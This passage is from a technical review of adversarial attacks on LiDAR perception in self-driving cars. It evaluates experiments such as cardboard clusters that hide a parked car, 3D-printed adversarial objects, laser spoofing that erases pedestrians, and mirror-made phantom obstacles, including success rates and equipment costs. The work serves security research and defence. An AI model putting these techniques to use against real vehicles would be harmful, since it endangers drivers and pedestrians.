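Bouras and colleagues emphasise that, compared with the medium diffusion attack, the smallest SegPGD attack did slightly more damage to CENet but only about half as much to RangeNet++. This fits the idea that many small steps overfit the substitute model.

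However, the contrast depends heavily on which SegPGD setting is used. With a limit of 0.016, SegPGD did more damage than the medium diffusion attack on both networks, and its scans were slightly closer to real ones by the paper's own measure of realism. Even FGSM, the simplest attack, did more damage than medium diffusion on both networks, with almost the same realism. SegPGD loses more of its effect in transfer, but an attacker would care more about how much damage is left.

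The diffusion attack compares better on cars. RangeNet++ still identified cars fairly well under the SegPGD and FGSM attacks in the table, but its car score fell by more than half under the medium diffusion attack. This drop matters for the majority-vote defence that Zhu and colleagues propose.

But the car result may be flawed, because Bouras and colleagues treat the label map as the correct answer even though the nudges can change what the diffusion model generates. If the model generates something that no longer looks like a car where the map says "car", RangeNet++ may be right to label it as something else. Small changes to a finished scan are less likely to cause this problem. Checking for it would require people to label the generated scans.

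The networks also segment the clean generated scans poorly. CENet reached only 9.2% mIoU on them and RangeNet++ only 18.9%, while recent networks reach about 65% on real SemanticKITTI scans. The medium diffusion attack lowered these scores to 4.9% for CENet and 11.3% for RangeNet++. Bouras and colleagues report relative drops to separate the attack's effect from the quality of the generated scans. Relative drops make it possible to compare the attacks with each other on these scans, but they don't show how much damage the attacks would do on real ones.

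The diffusion attack can also target a specific wrong label. In one scene, 35.8% of the pixels the network had labelled road became sidewalk, 13.1% became something else, and 51.1% stayed road. The first figure is close to the attack success rate that Zhu and colleagues use, but it comes from a single scene.

### Which changes a real object could produce

None of these studies built an object and scanned it. Several of the results would be hard to reproduce even in principle:

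| Attack | What it changes | Could a real object produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| 3DHacker and its successor | Nearly every point of one object, by a little | Only by reshaping the object precisely |
| Pang and colleagues | The points of one object, up to a set limit | Only by reshaping the object |
| NoPain; Zhao and colleagues | The shape of one object | Possibly, by manufacturing the new shape |
| Liu and Hu | An added item, with slightly moved points | The item, yes; the small movements, probably not |
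| Bouras and colleagues | The whole scan | No |

A 3D printer could make some of the altered shapes, but a LiDAR would not record the points that the attack calculated. It detects only the side facing it, and its beams hit the surface at positions that change as the vehicle moves. An attacker also can't reshape someone else's parked car, so attacks that alter the target object do not fit the vehicle-hiding scenario.

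Liu and Hu's attack comes closest, because it adds an ordinary item and leaves the rest of the scene alone. But its final step moves the item's points by amounts they describe as imperceptible, and a sensor's measurement error could easily hide such changes. Zhu and colleagues' search over positions avoids this problem but needs the model's scores.

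## Black-box against white-box on recorded scans

Zhu and colleagues report that, on recorded scans, a black-box attacker who can read PointNet's scores does almost as well as a white-box attacker who has the whole network. If that holds generally, a carmaker gains little by keeping its model's parameters secret. But the evidence is thin, consisting of plotted curves from 20 scenes per attack goal. Other researchers who ran both kinds of attack on LiDAR models got results ranging from a very large white-box lead to a large black-box lead, which shouldn't happen if both attacks work properly.

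### The results on SemanticKITTI

For each attack goal, Zhu and colleagues picked 20 scenes at random from SemanticKITTI's sequence 10, which they had kept out of the training data. Each scene is five consecutive scans, about half a second of driving. The black-box attack found positions for five clusters in each scene. The researchers then replaced the clusters 100 times with new random ones at the same positions and averaged the success rates. They did the same for four other segmentation networks.

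| Model | What it works on | Vehicle hiding | Road surface changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | Points, with one maximum per block | 82% | 78% |
| SqueezeSeg | Range image | 77% | 66% |
| Cylinder3D | Voxels in a cylindrical grid | 72% | 63% |
| PointNet++ | Points, grouped by neighbourhood | 69% | 60% |
| PointASNL | Neighbouring points plus sampled distant ones | 62% | 58% |

PointNet was the easiest of the five to attack, as expected, because it spreads the effect of any point over a whole block in a single step. The exact ranking is less certain because Zhu and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between scenes. If the standard deviation was 20 percentage points, an average over 20 scenes has a standard error of about 4.5 points. The five-point gap between PointNet and SqueezeSeg could then be due to chance, but the 20-point gap between PointNet and PointASNL probably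 isn't.

A lower success rate can also mean that the attack is poorly suited to the network. The black-box semantic loss relies on PointNet's critical points, which at best roughly indicate the points that matter to SqueezeSeg or Cylinder3D. Differences in class labels may also lower the rate. Zhu and colleagues merged the labels into seven classes for PointNet and PointNet++ but followed the official preprocessing for the other three networks. If those three kept road, sidewalk and parking area as separate classes, the attack had a narrower target than "ground".

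Zhu and colleagues attribute PointASNL's resistance to its ability to combine nearby and distant points. But in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) attribute a weakness in FocalFormer3D, a recent detector, to links between distant points. Its attention layers cover the whole scene, so altered points far from an object can disturb the object's features. Both explanations come from comparing whole networks that differ in many other ways, so neither is well established.

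### Fewer clusters, more frames and misplaced clusters

The attack improved with more clusters. In vehicle hiding, two clusters relabelled over 50% of the target points, and five relabelled around 80%. In one scene with several cars on the road, three clusters hid them.

Clusters at random positions had only a small effect, so PointNet's own mistakes probably don't explain much of the success rate. If they did, random placement would have scored well too. But random placement is a rather weak baseline. If the search area covers exactly nine independent blocks, all five random clusters miss the parked car's block 55% of the time. Random positions inside that block would have been a fairer test of how much the search contributes.

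Leaving out the semantic loss also lowered the success rate. Zhu and colleagues show the size of the drop only on the plot, so it is hard to judge whether the term is worth the many model calls that its saliency maps require.

The success rate fell as the same five positions had to work in more frames.

| Frames per scene | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle hiding | 83% | 73% | 63% | 55% |
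| Road surface changing | 78% | 67% | 54% | 36% |

(The 83% here and the 82% in the comparison of models are for the same setting. Zhu and colleagues don't explain the difference, which is too small to matter.)

Thirty frames cover three seconds, in which a car at 30 kilometres an hour travels 25 metres. Three seconds is closer to a real approach than half a second, so 55% and 36% are arguably more relevant than the headline figures. Zhu and colleagues suggest that road surface changing fell further because most scenes have many more ground points than vehicle points. That can't be the whole reason, since the success rate is a share of points rather than a count. But the road ahead also covers more area than a car, so it probably extends over several of PointNet's blocks, and five clusters may not be enough to cover them.

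To imitate careless placement, Zhu and colleagues moved each cluster in a random direction by up to a set distance.

| Largest shift | 0 m | 0.05 m | 0.10 m | 0.15 m | 0.20 m | 0.30 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle hiding | 83% | 79% | 77% | 74% | 69% | 61% |
| Road surface changing | 78% | 73% | 68% | 66% | 58% | 50% |

The attack still works despite these errors, but it is more sensitive to them than one might expect. The points of a random cluster can be up to 0.3 metres apart, yet a shift of at most 5 centimetres weakens the attack by four or five percentage points. The search seems to have tuned the centres quite finely to the recorded scans.

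Zhu and colleagues scored the positions on the same frames they had used to find them. The 100 new sets of clusters test whether the positions work for other shapes, but the scans stay the same. The success rates therefore have the same weakness as a classifier's accuracy on its training data. The attacker can record the street in advance, so the positions only have to work there, but they must work in later scans, which the victim will record from a slightly different path and perhaps with other traffic around. The physical tests avoid this problem because they use scans recorded after the search.

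### What the small gap measures

Zhu and colleagues describe the white-box attack as "slightly better" but give no figures for the difference and don't say in how many scenes it performed better.

Besides having different access to the model, the two attacks use different semantic losses and search methods. Both multiply the semantic loss by 0.1, but this loss is a distance between features in one attack and a distance in metres in the other, so it may have far more influence in one of them. The paper reports neither the number of Adam steps nor the number of generations, so it is unclear whether the attacks had equal computing time. The comparison is between two particular programs, and different settings could have widened or closed the gap.

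Both programs search the same fifteen coordinates. In any scene, the placement that relabels the most target points is therefore the same for both attackers, and access only affects how easily they find it. If each attack's shortfall is the distance between its success rate and the best possible one, then

white-box rate − black-box rate = black-box shortfall − white-box shortfall

Suppose the white-box attack reaches 84% and the black-box attack 82%. If the best possible rate is 85%, both searches are close to it. If it is 98%, both are poor, and a better white-box search could beat the black-box attack by up to 16 points. The results of Zhu and colleagues are compatible with either case.

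However, there is good reason to expect a small gap on this problem. With only fifteen coordinates, an attacker who can read the scores can estimate the gradient of the segmentation loss from sixteen evaluations, one at the current positions and one after a small shift in each coordinate. The exact gradient saves these evaluations but adds little information. It is also less useful than usual on PointNet, where a cluster that sets no maximum has a gradient of zero. White-box access should help much more when an attacker adjusts thousands of numbers, since estimating each gradient would take thousands of evaluations.

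### Why a white-box attack shouldn't lose

A white-box attacker can ignore the gradients and run the black-box attack. The best white-box attack is therefore at least as good as the best black-box attack, provided that both may make the same changes to the scan. A particular white-box attack can still do worse than a black-box attack, but only because it failed to find a better set of changes.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) compares black-box and white-box attacks to detect defences that only appear to work. If a black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one, the model's gradients are probably misleading, and the model is weaker than the white-box test suggests. Of nine defences from one machine-learning conference, seven relied on gradients that were unhelpful to an attacker. The paper's improved attacks broke six of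 these completely and one partially.

When a black-box attack beats a white-box attack on a network with no defence, the white-box attack's settings are the more likely cause. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends trying different step sizes and several random starting points. It also recommends doubling the number of steps. If that raises the success rate, the attack had not finished. According to the guide, gradient-free attacks should almost always do worse than gradient-based ones, and there should be very few inputs on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds.

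Zhu and colleagues report none of these checks. Their white-box attack passes the most basic test because it outperformed the black-box attack, but the narrow lead doesn't show that it was close to as effective as it could be.

### Reshaping an object to hide it

Two earlier studies compared black-box and white-box attacks on detectors. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, reshaped a cube so that Apollo 2.0 would not detect it. Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, shaped an object that hides a car from detectors when placed on its roof. The table below includes these studies, the results for PointNet and those of the testing framework *LiDAR-SHIELD*. A lower mIoU means a stronger attack.

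| Target | What the attacker changes | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | Positions of five clusters | Slightly better | 82% and 78% of target points |
| Apollo 2.0, 50 cm object | Shape of the object | Hidden in 32 of 45 cases (71%) | 28 of 45 (62%) |
| Apollo 2.0, 75 cm object | Shape of the object | Hidden in 23 of 45 cases (51%) | 16 of 45 (36%) |
| A version of PIXOR | Shape of a rooftop object | Nearly equal | Nearly equal |
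| LENet | Any pixel of the range image | 38.3% mIoU left | 19.5% mIoU left |

The white-box attack by Cao and colleagues needed gradients, which Apollo's preprocessing blocked. Apollo sorts the points into vertical cells and computes features such as the number of points in each cell. Moving a point slightly within its cell doesn't change the count, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Cao and colleagues replaced the count with a smooth approximation that spreads each point over the eight nearest cells of a 3D grid, then adjusted the object's shape with Adam. Their black-box attack didn't need gradients. In each round, it made 500 randomly altered copies of the current shapes and kept the best five.

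The 45 cases are different positions and orientations of the object. If they were independent, the difference between two such success rates would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so leads of 9 and 16 points could both be due to chance. The white-box attack's lead may also understate the value of full access, because its gradients were approximate. Its objects were visibly smoother, which should make them easier to manufacture, but the success rates don't reflect this.

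The black-box attack on Apollo also needed more access than its name suggests. Like the attack on PointNet, it is score-based. It ranked shapes by the confidence the network assigns to each cell, an intermediate result that later stages turn into a list of obstacles.

Tu and colleagues found an even smaller gap. Like Cheng and colleagues, they reshaped a sphere by adjusting 486 coordinates, about 32 times as many as in the attack on PointNet. The black-box version used a genetic algorithm with a population of 16 and averaged 100 queries for each candidate, or 1,600 queries per generation. In their plot of the share of cars that the detector still found, the curves for the two attacks almost coincide. A plain sphere of the same size had little effect, so most of the attack's effect came from the shape.

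This gives better evidence than the PointNet comparison did that a search without gradients can catch up with one that uses them. Tu and colleagues designed each object on one set of 6,864 vehicles and tested it on another 6,544, so the results don't depend on tuning to the test scans. But the same caution about shortfalls applies, since two curves can also coincide when both attacks fall equally short of the best object.

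The standard version of PIXOR records only whether each small cube of space contains a point, which stops gradients from reaching the points. The researchers therefore compared the attacks on a variant that records point density. On the standard version, they used only the black-box attack, which hid 77.3% of the cars. If part of a system blocks gradients in this way, an attacker who has all the parameters may still prefer a gradient-free search.

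### A black-box attack that wins by a wide margin

*LiDAR-SHIELD* tested LENet, a network that segments range images, on SemanticKITTI. Its white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the input slightly in the direction that raises the model's loss and keeps every change within a fixed limit. Its black-box attack, Square Attack, picks a random square in the image, changes the values inside it by the maximum allowed amount and keeps the change if the model does worse.

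| Attack on LENet | Limit on each value | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.7% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 43.9% |
| PGD | 0.3 | 38.3% |
| PGD | 0.5 | 34.7% |
| Square Attack | 0.3 | 19.5% |

Square Attack did far more damage than PGD at the same limit, and more than PGD did even at 0.5. Any change that is allowed at a limit of 0.3 is also allowed at 0.5. So a set of changes that leaves LENet with 19.5% was available to PGD in that test too, and PGD missed it by about 15 points. (This assumes that both attacks used the same scans, which seems likely because the score without an attack is the same.)

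The result is more surprising because gradients should be a great advantage on a problem of this size. PGD received 40 exact gradients. Square Attack could make only 1,000 queries, too few to estimate even one full gradient by changing pixels one at a time, since the range image has 64 × 1,024 = 65,536 pixels.

The most likely explanation is that PGD was badly tuned. It started from the unaltered scan and took 40 steps, each one-fortieth of the limit, so a value could reach the limit only if every step went in the same direction. If the gradient pushed a value up in 30 steps and down in 10, it ended at (30 − 10)/40, or half the limit. Square Attack moves values to the limit in a single step. The framework's own attack on detectors uses slightly larger steps and a random start, and it would have been easy to try the same for segmentation.

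The loss may also be a cause. PGD here uses the segmentation network's own loss, and if that is mainly cross-entropy, points that are already mislabelled dominate the gradient. Bouras and colleagues attacked range images with the method from *SegPGD* (2022), which lowers mIoU further than ordinary PGD in the same number of steps.

Even SegPGD can do much less damage than other attacks. In one test on a network trained to resist attacks, SegPGD left 45.3% of pixels correctly labelled, while a combination of attacks from *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* left only 28.1%. One of these attacks ignores pixels that are already wrong, another gives rare classes more weight, and a third uses a loss whose gradient fades as a pixel becomes more clearly wrong. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024) likewise finds that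 no single attack is always best and recommends using a varied set.

Other results in *LiDAR-SHIELD* also suggest that its white-box attacks miss the strongest perturbations. On SemanticPOSS, a dataset recorded on a university campus, raising the limit from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered LENet's mIoU only from 29.1% to 28.8%. Athalye and colleagues list this lack of progress among the signs that a gradient attack is failing. When PGD added points to KITTI scans, the detector SECOND kept 65% of its original accuracy if the points could move by up to 0.5 metres, but 71% if they could move by up to 0.7 metres. Any solution allowed under the smaller limit is also allowed under the larger one, so the 0.7-metre attack missed a stronger solution.

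*LiDAR-SHIELD* describes white-box attacks as setting an upper bound on the risk, but does not explain why a simple random search lowered LENet's mIoU more than PGD, a white-box attack, did. A developer who tested LENet only with PGD would have measured 38.3% mIoU under attack, about twice its mIoU under the random search.

### A large gap can mislead too

Chandorkar and colleagues found the opposite. They attacked four detectors on the nuScenes and Waymo driving datasets. LiDAttack, the black-box search for small added objects, typically reduced average precision (a standard accuracy score for detectors) by less than 2.6%. A white-box attack that moves existing points reduced it by up to 91%. They conclude that the models are robust to black-box attacks.

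But LiDAttack adds a few points beside a target, while the white-box attack shifts the scan's existing points. Shifting points would be more powerful at any level of access to the model. The white-box attachment attack is a closer match to LiDAttack because it also adds points. The table shows how much each attack reduced average precision for cars on nuScenes.

| Detector | White-box attachment | LiDAttack |
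|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 3.9% | −0.1% |
| FocalFormer3D | 7.8% | 0.3% |
| PillarNeSt | 32.2% | 0.0% |
| PointPillars | 85.4% | 0.0% |

The white-box attack still does better on every detector, but its lead ranges from 4 to 85 percentage points. The near-zero results for LiDAttack also look odd beside other tests. In *LiDAR-SHIELD*, an attack based on LiDAttack with 20 points cut SECOND's accuracy on KITTI by about a quarter, and the original LiDAttack paper reports much higher success rates, including against PointPillars. Those tests used other data and settings, but the disagreement reflects how each study ran the attack more than how well keeping a detector's internals secret protects it.

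### What secrecy might protect

For the attack on PointNet, the small gap between score access and full access suggests that hiding the parameters offers little protection if the attacker can still submit altered scans and read a score for every point. Other kinds of secrecy may still help, since random placement, which roughly represents an attacker who knows nothing about the model, had little effect. Adding access to the scores made a much larger difference than going from the scores to full access. A carmaker might therefore gain more by stopping outsiders from running its perception software than by protecting the parameters alone, although in practice the same measures would probably do both.

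Zhu and colleagues don't report results for an attacker between the black-box and white-box cases, who finds positions using their own PointNet and places objects in front of a car with a different one. Attacks on single objects often fail to transfer to other networks, but Tu and colleagues had more success with networks of the same design. They trained two copies of PIXOR from different random starting points and optimised an object for each. The first object hid 53.9% of cars from the second network, and the second hid 73.5% from the first. Knowing the type of network may therefore be enough for a fairly effective attack, at least with a specially shaped object.

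Security engineers generally assume that the attacker knows how a system works, a rule known as Kerckhoffs' principle. Cao and colleagues use the same idea to justify focusing on white-box attacks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* allows a defender to keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. A network's parameters fit this description poorly because every car in the fleet carries a copy, and replacing them means training and testing a new model. The results for PIXOR suggest that an object made for the old network could still work against the new one.

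## Tests with real objects and a real LiDAR

Zhu and colleagues' attack worked better on a real parked car than in simulation, although attacks usually get weaker in physical tests because real objects sit slightly out of place and real sensors make errors. Three pieces of cardboard changed the predicted labels of 97.7% of the points on the car, while five simulated clusters changed 82% on recorded scans. All of the outdoor tests used the black-box attack, so the study doesn't compare it with a white-box attack under physical conditions.

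### One parked car

The LiDAR was an Ouster OS1-64, a spinning sensor with 64 beams, mounted on the roof of a sedan. The researchers attacked their own PointNet, which they had trained on SemanticKITTI and on scans from the same LiDAR in three parking lots and on two campus roads. For each test, they recorded the scene, ran the search on the recordings and put three pieces of cardboard at the positions it found. Each piece stood on a poster stand and was at most 30 centimetres across, like the random clusters.

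They set up three scenes. In two, they tried to hide a parked black car. The third was an empty part of a parking lot that they wanted PointNet to label as vegetation. For one car, they show only example scans. They drove towards the other from 20 metres away to 5 metres, and repeated the drive with several changes.

| Test | Frames | Success rate | Frames beyond 10 m with no vehicle points left |
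|---|---|---|---|
| Straight approach | 70 | 97.7% | 44 of 47 (93.6%) |
| Approach from several directions | 210 | 96.0% | 133 of 143 (93.0%) |
| Cardboard moved by up to 0.3 m | 69 | 96.0% | 41 of 46 (89.1%) |
| Two traffic signs and a billboard instead of cardboard | 65 | 95.8% | 43 of 44 (97.7%) |
| Another car passing | 76 | 72.3% | Not reported |

In the last row, the paper's wording could also mean the share of frames in which the car disappeared, not the share of its points labelled ground. (55 of 76 frames would be 72.4%, so that reading nearly fits.)

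All 490 frames from these tests show the same car in the same place, and consecutive frames are almost identical, so as evidence about parked cars in general they are closer to one observation than to 490.

The test with signs and a billboard supports the claim that the objects' shape doesn't matter, at least for upright panels. It provides little evidence about bulkier objects such as bins or bushes.

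Zhu and colleagues also varied the sedan's speed from 5 to 25 miles per hour (8 to 40 kilometres per hour). Vehicle hiding stayed between 96% and 99%, and road surface changing stayed at 71% or 72%. They don't give the number of frames at each speed. If the LiDAR scanned ten times a second, one drive at the top speed would have produced only about 13 frames over the 15 metres.

In 2022, Zhu and colleagues presented a demonstration of the attack at a workshop on vehicle security. They used the same type of LiDAR and cardboard on poster stands, and covered both attack goals, but published no new success rates.

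### The last ten metres

The attack got weaker as the sedan came closer. On the straight approach, the parked car disappeared completely in 93.6% of the frames from beyond 10 metres, but in only 12 of the 23 frames (52.2%) from within 10 metres. For the other drives, Zhu and colleagues report complete hiding only beyond 10 metres.

The paper's counts of fully hidden frames don't quite match. The breakdown by distance gives 44 + 12 = 56, but the paper also says that the car was fully hidden in 54 frames and partly visible in the other 16. The error makes little difference, since the fully hidden share is 77% with 54 frames and 80% with 56.

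The success rate drops at close range partly because a closer car returns more points, and the attack fails on a frame if even one point keeps the label "vehicle". If the car has five times as many points within 10 metres, roughly the ratio between near and far cars in KITTI, and the attack succeeds or fails on each point independently, the share of fully hidden frames would fall from 93.6% to 0.936⁵, or 72%. The measured share is lower, at 52%, so the attack probably weakened in other ways, though 23 frames from one drive are not enough to confirm this.

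"Hidden" may also overstate the result. If the success rate was 100% in the 54 fully hidden frames, it would have to average about 90% in the other 16 to give the overall rate of 97.7%. The five to ten points still labeled "vehicle" in each of those 16 frames would then be about a tenth of the car's points, so the whole car would have only 50 to 100 points, far fewer than cars at similar distances in KITTI.

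More likely, some of the car's points got a third label, such as vegetation or building. These points no longer count as vehicle, so the car is "hidden", but they lower the attack success rate because they aren't labelled ground. A driving system might still avoid them.

### Why cardboard did better than simulated clusters

The gap between the physical and digital results is larger than the headline figures suggest. The 82% figure comes from scenes of only five frames. Over 30 recorded frames, the rates were 55% for vehicle hiding and 36% for road surface changing. Outdoors, with fewer objects, they were 97.7% and about 71%.

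The digital and outdoor results probably differ mainly because of the choice of scene. The digital result is an average over 20 randomly chosen street scenes, some of which may well have had success rates above 97%. The outdoor result comes from one car in a parking lot, and Zhu and colleagues don't say how they chose it or whether they tried others.

The test with displaced cardboard also suggests that this was an easy scene. Moving each piece by up to 0.3 metres lowered the success rate by less than two percentage points, compared with 22 points for the same error on recorded scans. If the exact positions mattered so little, cardboard in many other places near the car might have worked too. A drive with cardboard at random positions would have tested this, but Zhu and colleagues don't report one.

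They also don't report how PointNet labelled the car during the same approach without any cardboard. Their example scans show that PointNet recognised the car from 15 metres away, but it may have made mistakes at other distances. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, tested a flowerpot and a box as well as their printed LiDAttack object, which showed how often the detectors failed when the object wasn't adversarial.

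The model may have been easy to fool. SemanticKITTI was recorded with a different LiDAR in a different country, so PointNet had to learn how cars look in Ouster scans mostly from the team's own data. If there were few of these scans, it may have scored "vehicle" only slightly higher than "ground", and a small change in the global feature would have been enough to change the labels. The paper doesn't report the number of these scans, the model's accuracy on them, or whether the test took place in one of the three parking lots used for training.

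The researchers also had the advantage of recording the scene with the same sedan and LiDAR that they later attacked. A real attacker would have to guess the victim's sensor height and path. The success rate hardly fell when the sedan approached from several directions, so the path may not matter much, but nobody tested a different LiDAR or mounting height.

The test with the passing car had by far the lowest success rate for vehicle hiding, and it was the only one in which the surroundings changed after the search. PointNet's structure may explain this. If the passing car was in the same block as the parked one, its points could raise the entries of the global feature that favour "vehicle", and the cardboard could not lower them again. This problem would be common on busy streets. However, three simulated clusters did hide several cars at once in one SemanticKITTI scene, where the search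 could take all the cars into account.

The sedan averaged about 8 kilometres per hour on the straight approach, since 70 frames at ten scans a second take seven seconds. This low speed probably explains little of the attack's success, because the success rate was just as high at 40 kilometres per hour.

The physical differences between real cardboard and the simulated clusters could also have strengthened the attack, but their effect should have been greatest within 10 metres, where the attack was weakest.

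### White-box objects from a 3D printer

The closest physical evidence on white-box attacks comes from Tsai, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Adversarial Objects against Deep Learning Models*. They attacked a PointNet++ that classifies single objects, with full access to its gradients. They shifted the points of computer models from ModelNet40 until PointNet++ misclassified the object, while penalising points that strayed from the original shape or from their neighbours. At each step, they used a different random subset of the points so that the attack would not depend on particular points. They then turned the shifted points into a closed surface that a 3D printer could reproduce.

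The attack lost much of its effect before anything was printed. The table gives averages over six kinds of object, such as cars and chairs.

| Points given to PointNet++ | Any wrong class | A randomly chosen wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| The shifted points themselves | 100% | 72% |
| Points on the new surface closest to the shifted ones | 95% | 61% |
| Random points on the new surface | 50% | 7% |

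The last row is the most realistic, because a scanner doesn't sample points to suit the attacker. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the attack relies on points in particular regions, and that sampling the surface evenly leaves too few points there. Zhu and colleagues avoid this weakness by redrawing their clusters throughout the search.

Tsai and colleagues printed ten objects and scanned them with a desktop 3D scanner. Seven still fooled PointNet++. The failures were mostly complex objects, on which the scanner missed most of the points. Bowls and cups were also difficult because the scanner couldn't capture their insides properly.

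The 70% figure is a share of objects and the 97.7% figure is a share of points on one car, so they don't show that the black-box attack works better in the real world. Tsai and colleagues changed the shape of the object they wanted PointNet++ to misclassify, while Zhu and colleagues left the target unchanged and added other objects near it. The two studies also used different networks and tasks. A desktop scanner captures the complete surface of a small object from close up, while a LiDAR on a car records only the side facing the sensor.

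A proper comparison would run both searches on the same recordings, then place the same objects at each set of positions and drive past them. The straight approach to the black car would be a poor test because the black-box attack already relabelled 97.7% of the points there, so a white-box attack could improve on it by at most 2.3 percentage points. Road surface changing, or a scene with passing traffic, would leave room for a larger difference.

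### Adding points with a laser

An attacker can also add points without placing any object, by firing laser pulses at the LiDAR. The LiDAR can register these pulses as echoes and record points where there is nothing. Researchers call this LiDAR spoofing. The studies below tested object detectors and complete driving systems, so they show how well an attacker can add or remove points, but not how PointNet would label the rest of the scene.

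In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) could add at most 200 points to a scan from a Velodyne VLP-16, all within a viewing angle of 10 degrees. A real car just ahead returns about 2,000 points, but a car partly hidden behind another may return very few, and the detectors didn't check whether anything was blocking the view. Sixty points were therefore enough to create a fake car about 80% of the time on three detectors. Sun and colleagues also designed defences based on the missing check.

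This attack needs no access to the model, not even queries, so it is "black-box" in a stricter sense than the attack on PointNet. The laser experiments showed only how many points an attacker could add and where. The success rates come from adding such points to KITTI scans in software.

In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) extended these results by using better equipment to add more than 6,000 points to scans from the VLP-16, enough to draw a whole car. But their measurements also undermined the earlier results, because of the seven LiDARs on which they measured injection, the VLP-16 was the only one on which they could choose the pattern. Newer sensors vary the timing of their pulses or mark them so that the sensor can recognise its own echoes. These features are meant to prevent interference between LiDARs, but they also hinder attackers.

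Even on the VLP-16, each injected point was off by about 10 centimetres within a scan, and the whole pattern shifted by about 35 centimetres from one scan to the next. Random timing makes the errors far larger, typically 1.5 metres on one newer sensor and 33 metres on the Ouster OS1-32. Using a laser on these sensors would therefore be impractical for an attack like the one on PointNet, which depends on putting small clusters in particular places. A piece of cardboard avoids this problem because it stays where the attacker puts it.

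Sato and colleagues could add only 28 points to scans from the OS1-32, which belongs to the same product family as the LiDAR on Zhu and colleagues' sedan. Sato's team lacked a laser of the right wavelength, so this result doesn't show that the sensor is secure.

They then simulated how the timing errors would affect detectors. On average, a fake car fooled detectors trained on KITTI between 16% and 34% of the time, compared with 80% to 100% without the errors. But a PointPillars model trained on nuScenes detected the fake car every time, even with random timing. The protection the sensor provides therefore depends on how readily the detector classifies a messy group of points as a car.

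Removing points was easier than drawing them, because the attacker doesn't need to know when the LiDAR fires. A rapid stream of pulses drowns out the real echoes and scatters the points at random distances. In an outdoor test, this made five real cars disappear from Apollo's detector for more than ten seconds. Sato and colleagues call this attack black-box and the pattern-drawing one white-box, but these labels refer to knowledge of the LiDAR's timing, not access to the neural network.

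### Lasers against a moving car

Until recently, nobody had tested laser attacks on a vehicle approaching at more than 5 kilometres per hour, because the attacker has to keep the beam on a small sensor. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a system that tracks a LiDAR automatically for *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025). On a private test road, they attacked a car driving at up to 60 kilometres per hour from as far as 110 metres away. At 60 kilometres per hour, the detector missed a pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres from the pedestrian, which is about the car's braking distance, excluding reaction time.

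Braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so a car at 40 kilometres per hour would need about 9 metres to brake. In Zhu and colleagues' test, the parked car often became partly visible again within 10 metres, which would leave a car at that speed almost no margin.

A second experiment shows why tests need a control. It used a LiDAR that marks its pulses, and an attack modified to get around the marking. At 60 kilometres per hour and 20 to 30 metres from the pedestrian, the attack success rate was 50%. But the detector missed the pedestrian 51% of the time at that distance without any attack, so the attack made no visible difference. At 30 to 40 metres the attack had a clear effect, raising the miss rate from 47% to 87%.

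Sato and colleagues also attacked a small self-driving vehicle running Autoware, which neither Zhu and colleagues nor Tsai and colleagues did. Normally the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car. When the laser removed the inflatable car's points from the scan, the vehicle drove into it at about 5 kilometres per hour. In another test, the vehicle was travelling at 15 kilometres per hour when it stopped for a wall that existed only in the scan. The vehicle used an older LiDAR and found obstacles by grouping nearby points, without a neural network. The attack changed the sensor's data, so it didn't involve querying or copying a model.

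But laser attacks have serious practical limits. The attacker needs a clear view of the sensor and must stay within range while the car approaches. The researchers also assumed a straight, flat road and a known LiDAR height. Their system tracked one LiDAR at a time, but many self-driving cars carry several. The parts cost about $2,300, and the laboratory instruments and laptop that ran the system cost another $11,400, although there are cheaper replacements for the most expensive instrument.

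*D-SLAMSpoof*, by Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), uses a laser to inject points that mislead the software that works out a vehicle's position by matching successive scans. Earlier attacks of this kind often failed in places with many distinctive features, such as city streets, but this one succeeded more often there. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) examines the rapid-pulse attack and describes the resulting points as almost random noise, with too little structure to recover the scene from them alone.

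### Adding points with a mirror

A mirror can create false points without any electronics. If a laser beam hits a mirror, bounces to a wall and returns the same way, the LiDAR treats the whole path as a straight line. With a mirror 6 metres away and a wall 4 metres from the mirror, the LiDAR records a point 10 metres away, in empty space behind the mirror. If the mirror sends the beam towards the sky instead, no echo returns, and the scan has a gap.

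In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) tested both effects with mirrors that cost about $60 in total and an Ouster OS1-128 LiDAR on a test vehicle. To hide an object, they put a mirror between the stationary vehicle and a traffic cone 4 metres ahead. The cone disappeared from the scan at every mirror angle they tested. A solid board would also have blocked the view of the cone, but it would have shown up as an obstacle itself. The mirror has to cover the object from the sensor's point of view, so hiding a parked car would take a far larger mirror than hiding the half-metre cone.

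To create a false obstacle, they put up an array of mirror tiles and drove towards it at 8 kilometres per hour from about 20 metres away. Every configuration produced false points, and larger arrays produced denser groups of them. The largest array, about 0.6 square metres, produced a group that resembled a real vehicle in size and shape. On a vehicle running Autoware, such points led to false detections and emergency braking.

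Yahia and colleagues needed no access to the perception model, but the false obstacle appeared only within a range of distances that depended on the mirror's angle and size. At some angles it was visible only briefly, when the vehicle was already close. The attack also requires something suitable for the mirror to reflect, and a vehicle on a slightly different path would detect a different reflection or none.

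## From wrong labels to driving decisions, and the defences in between

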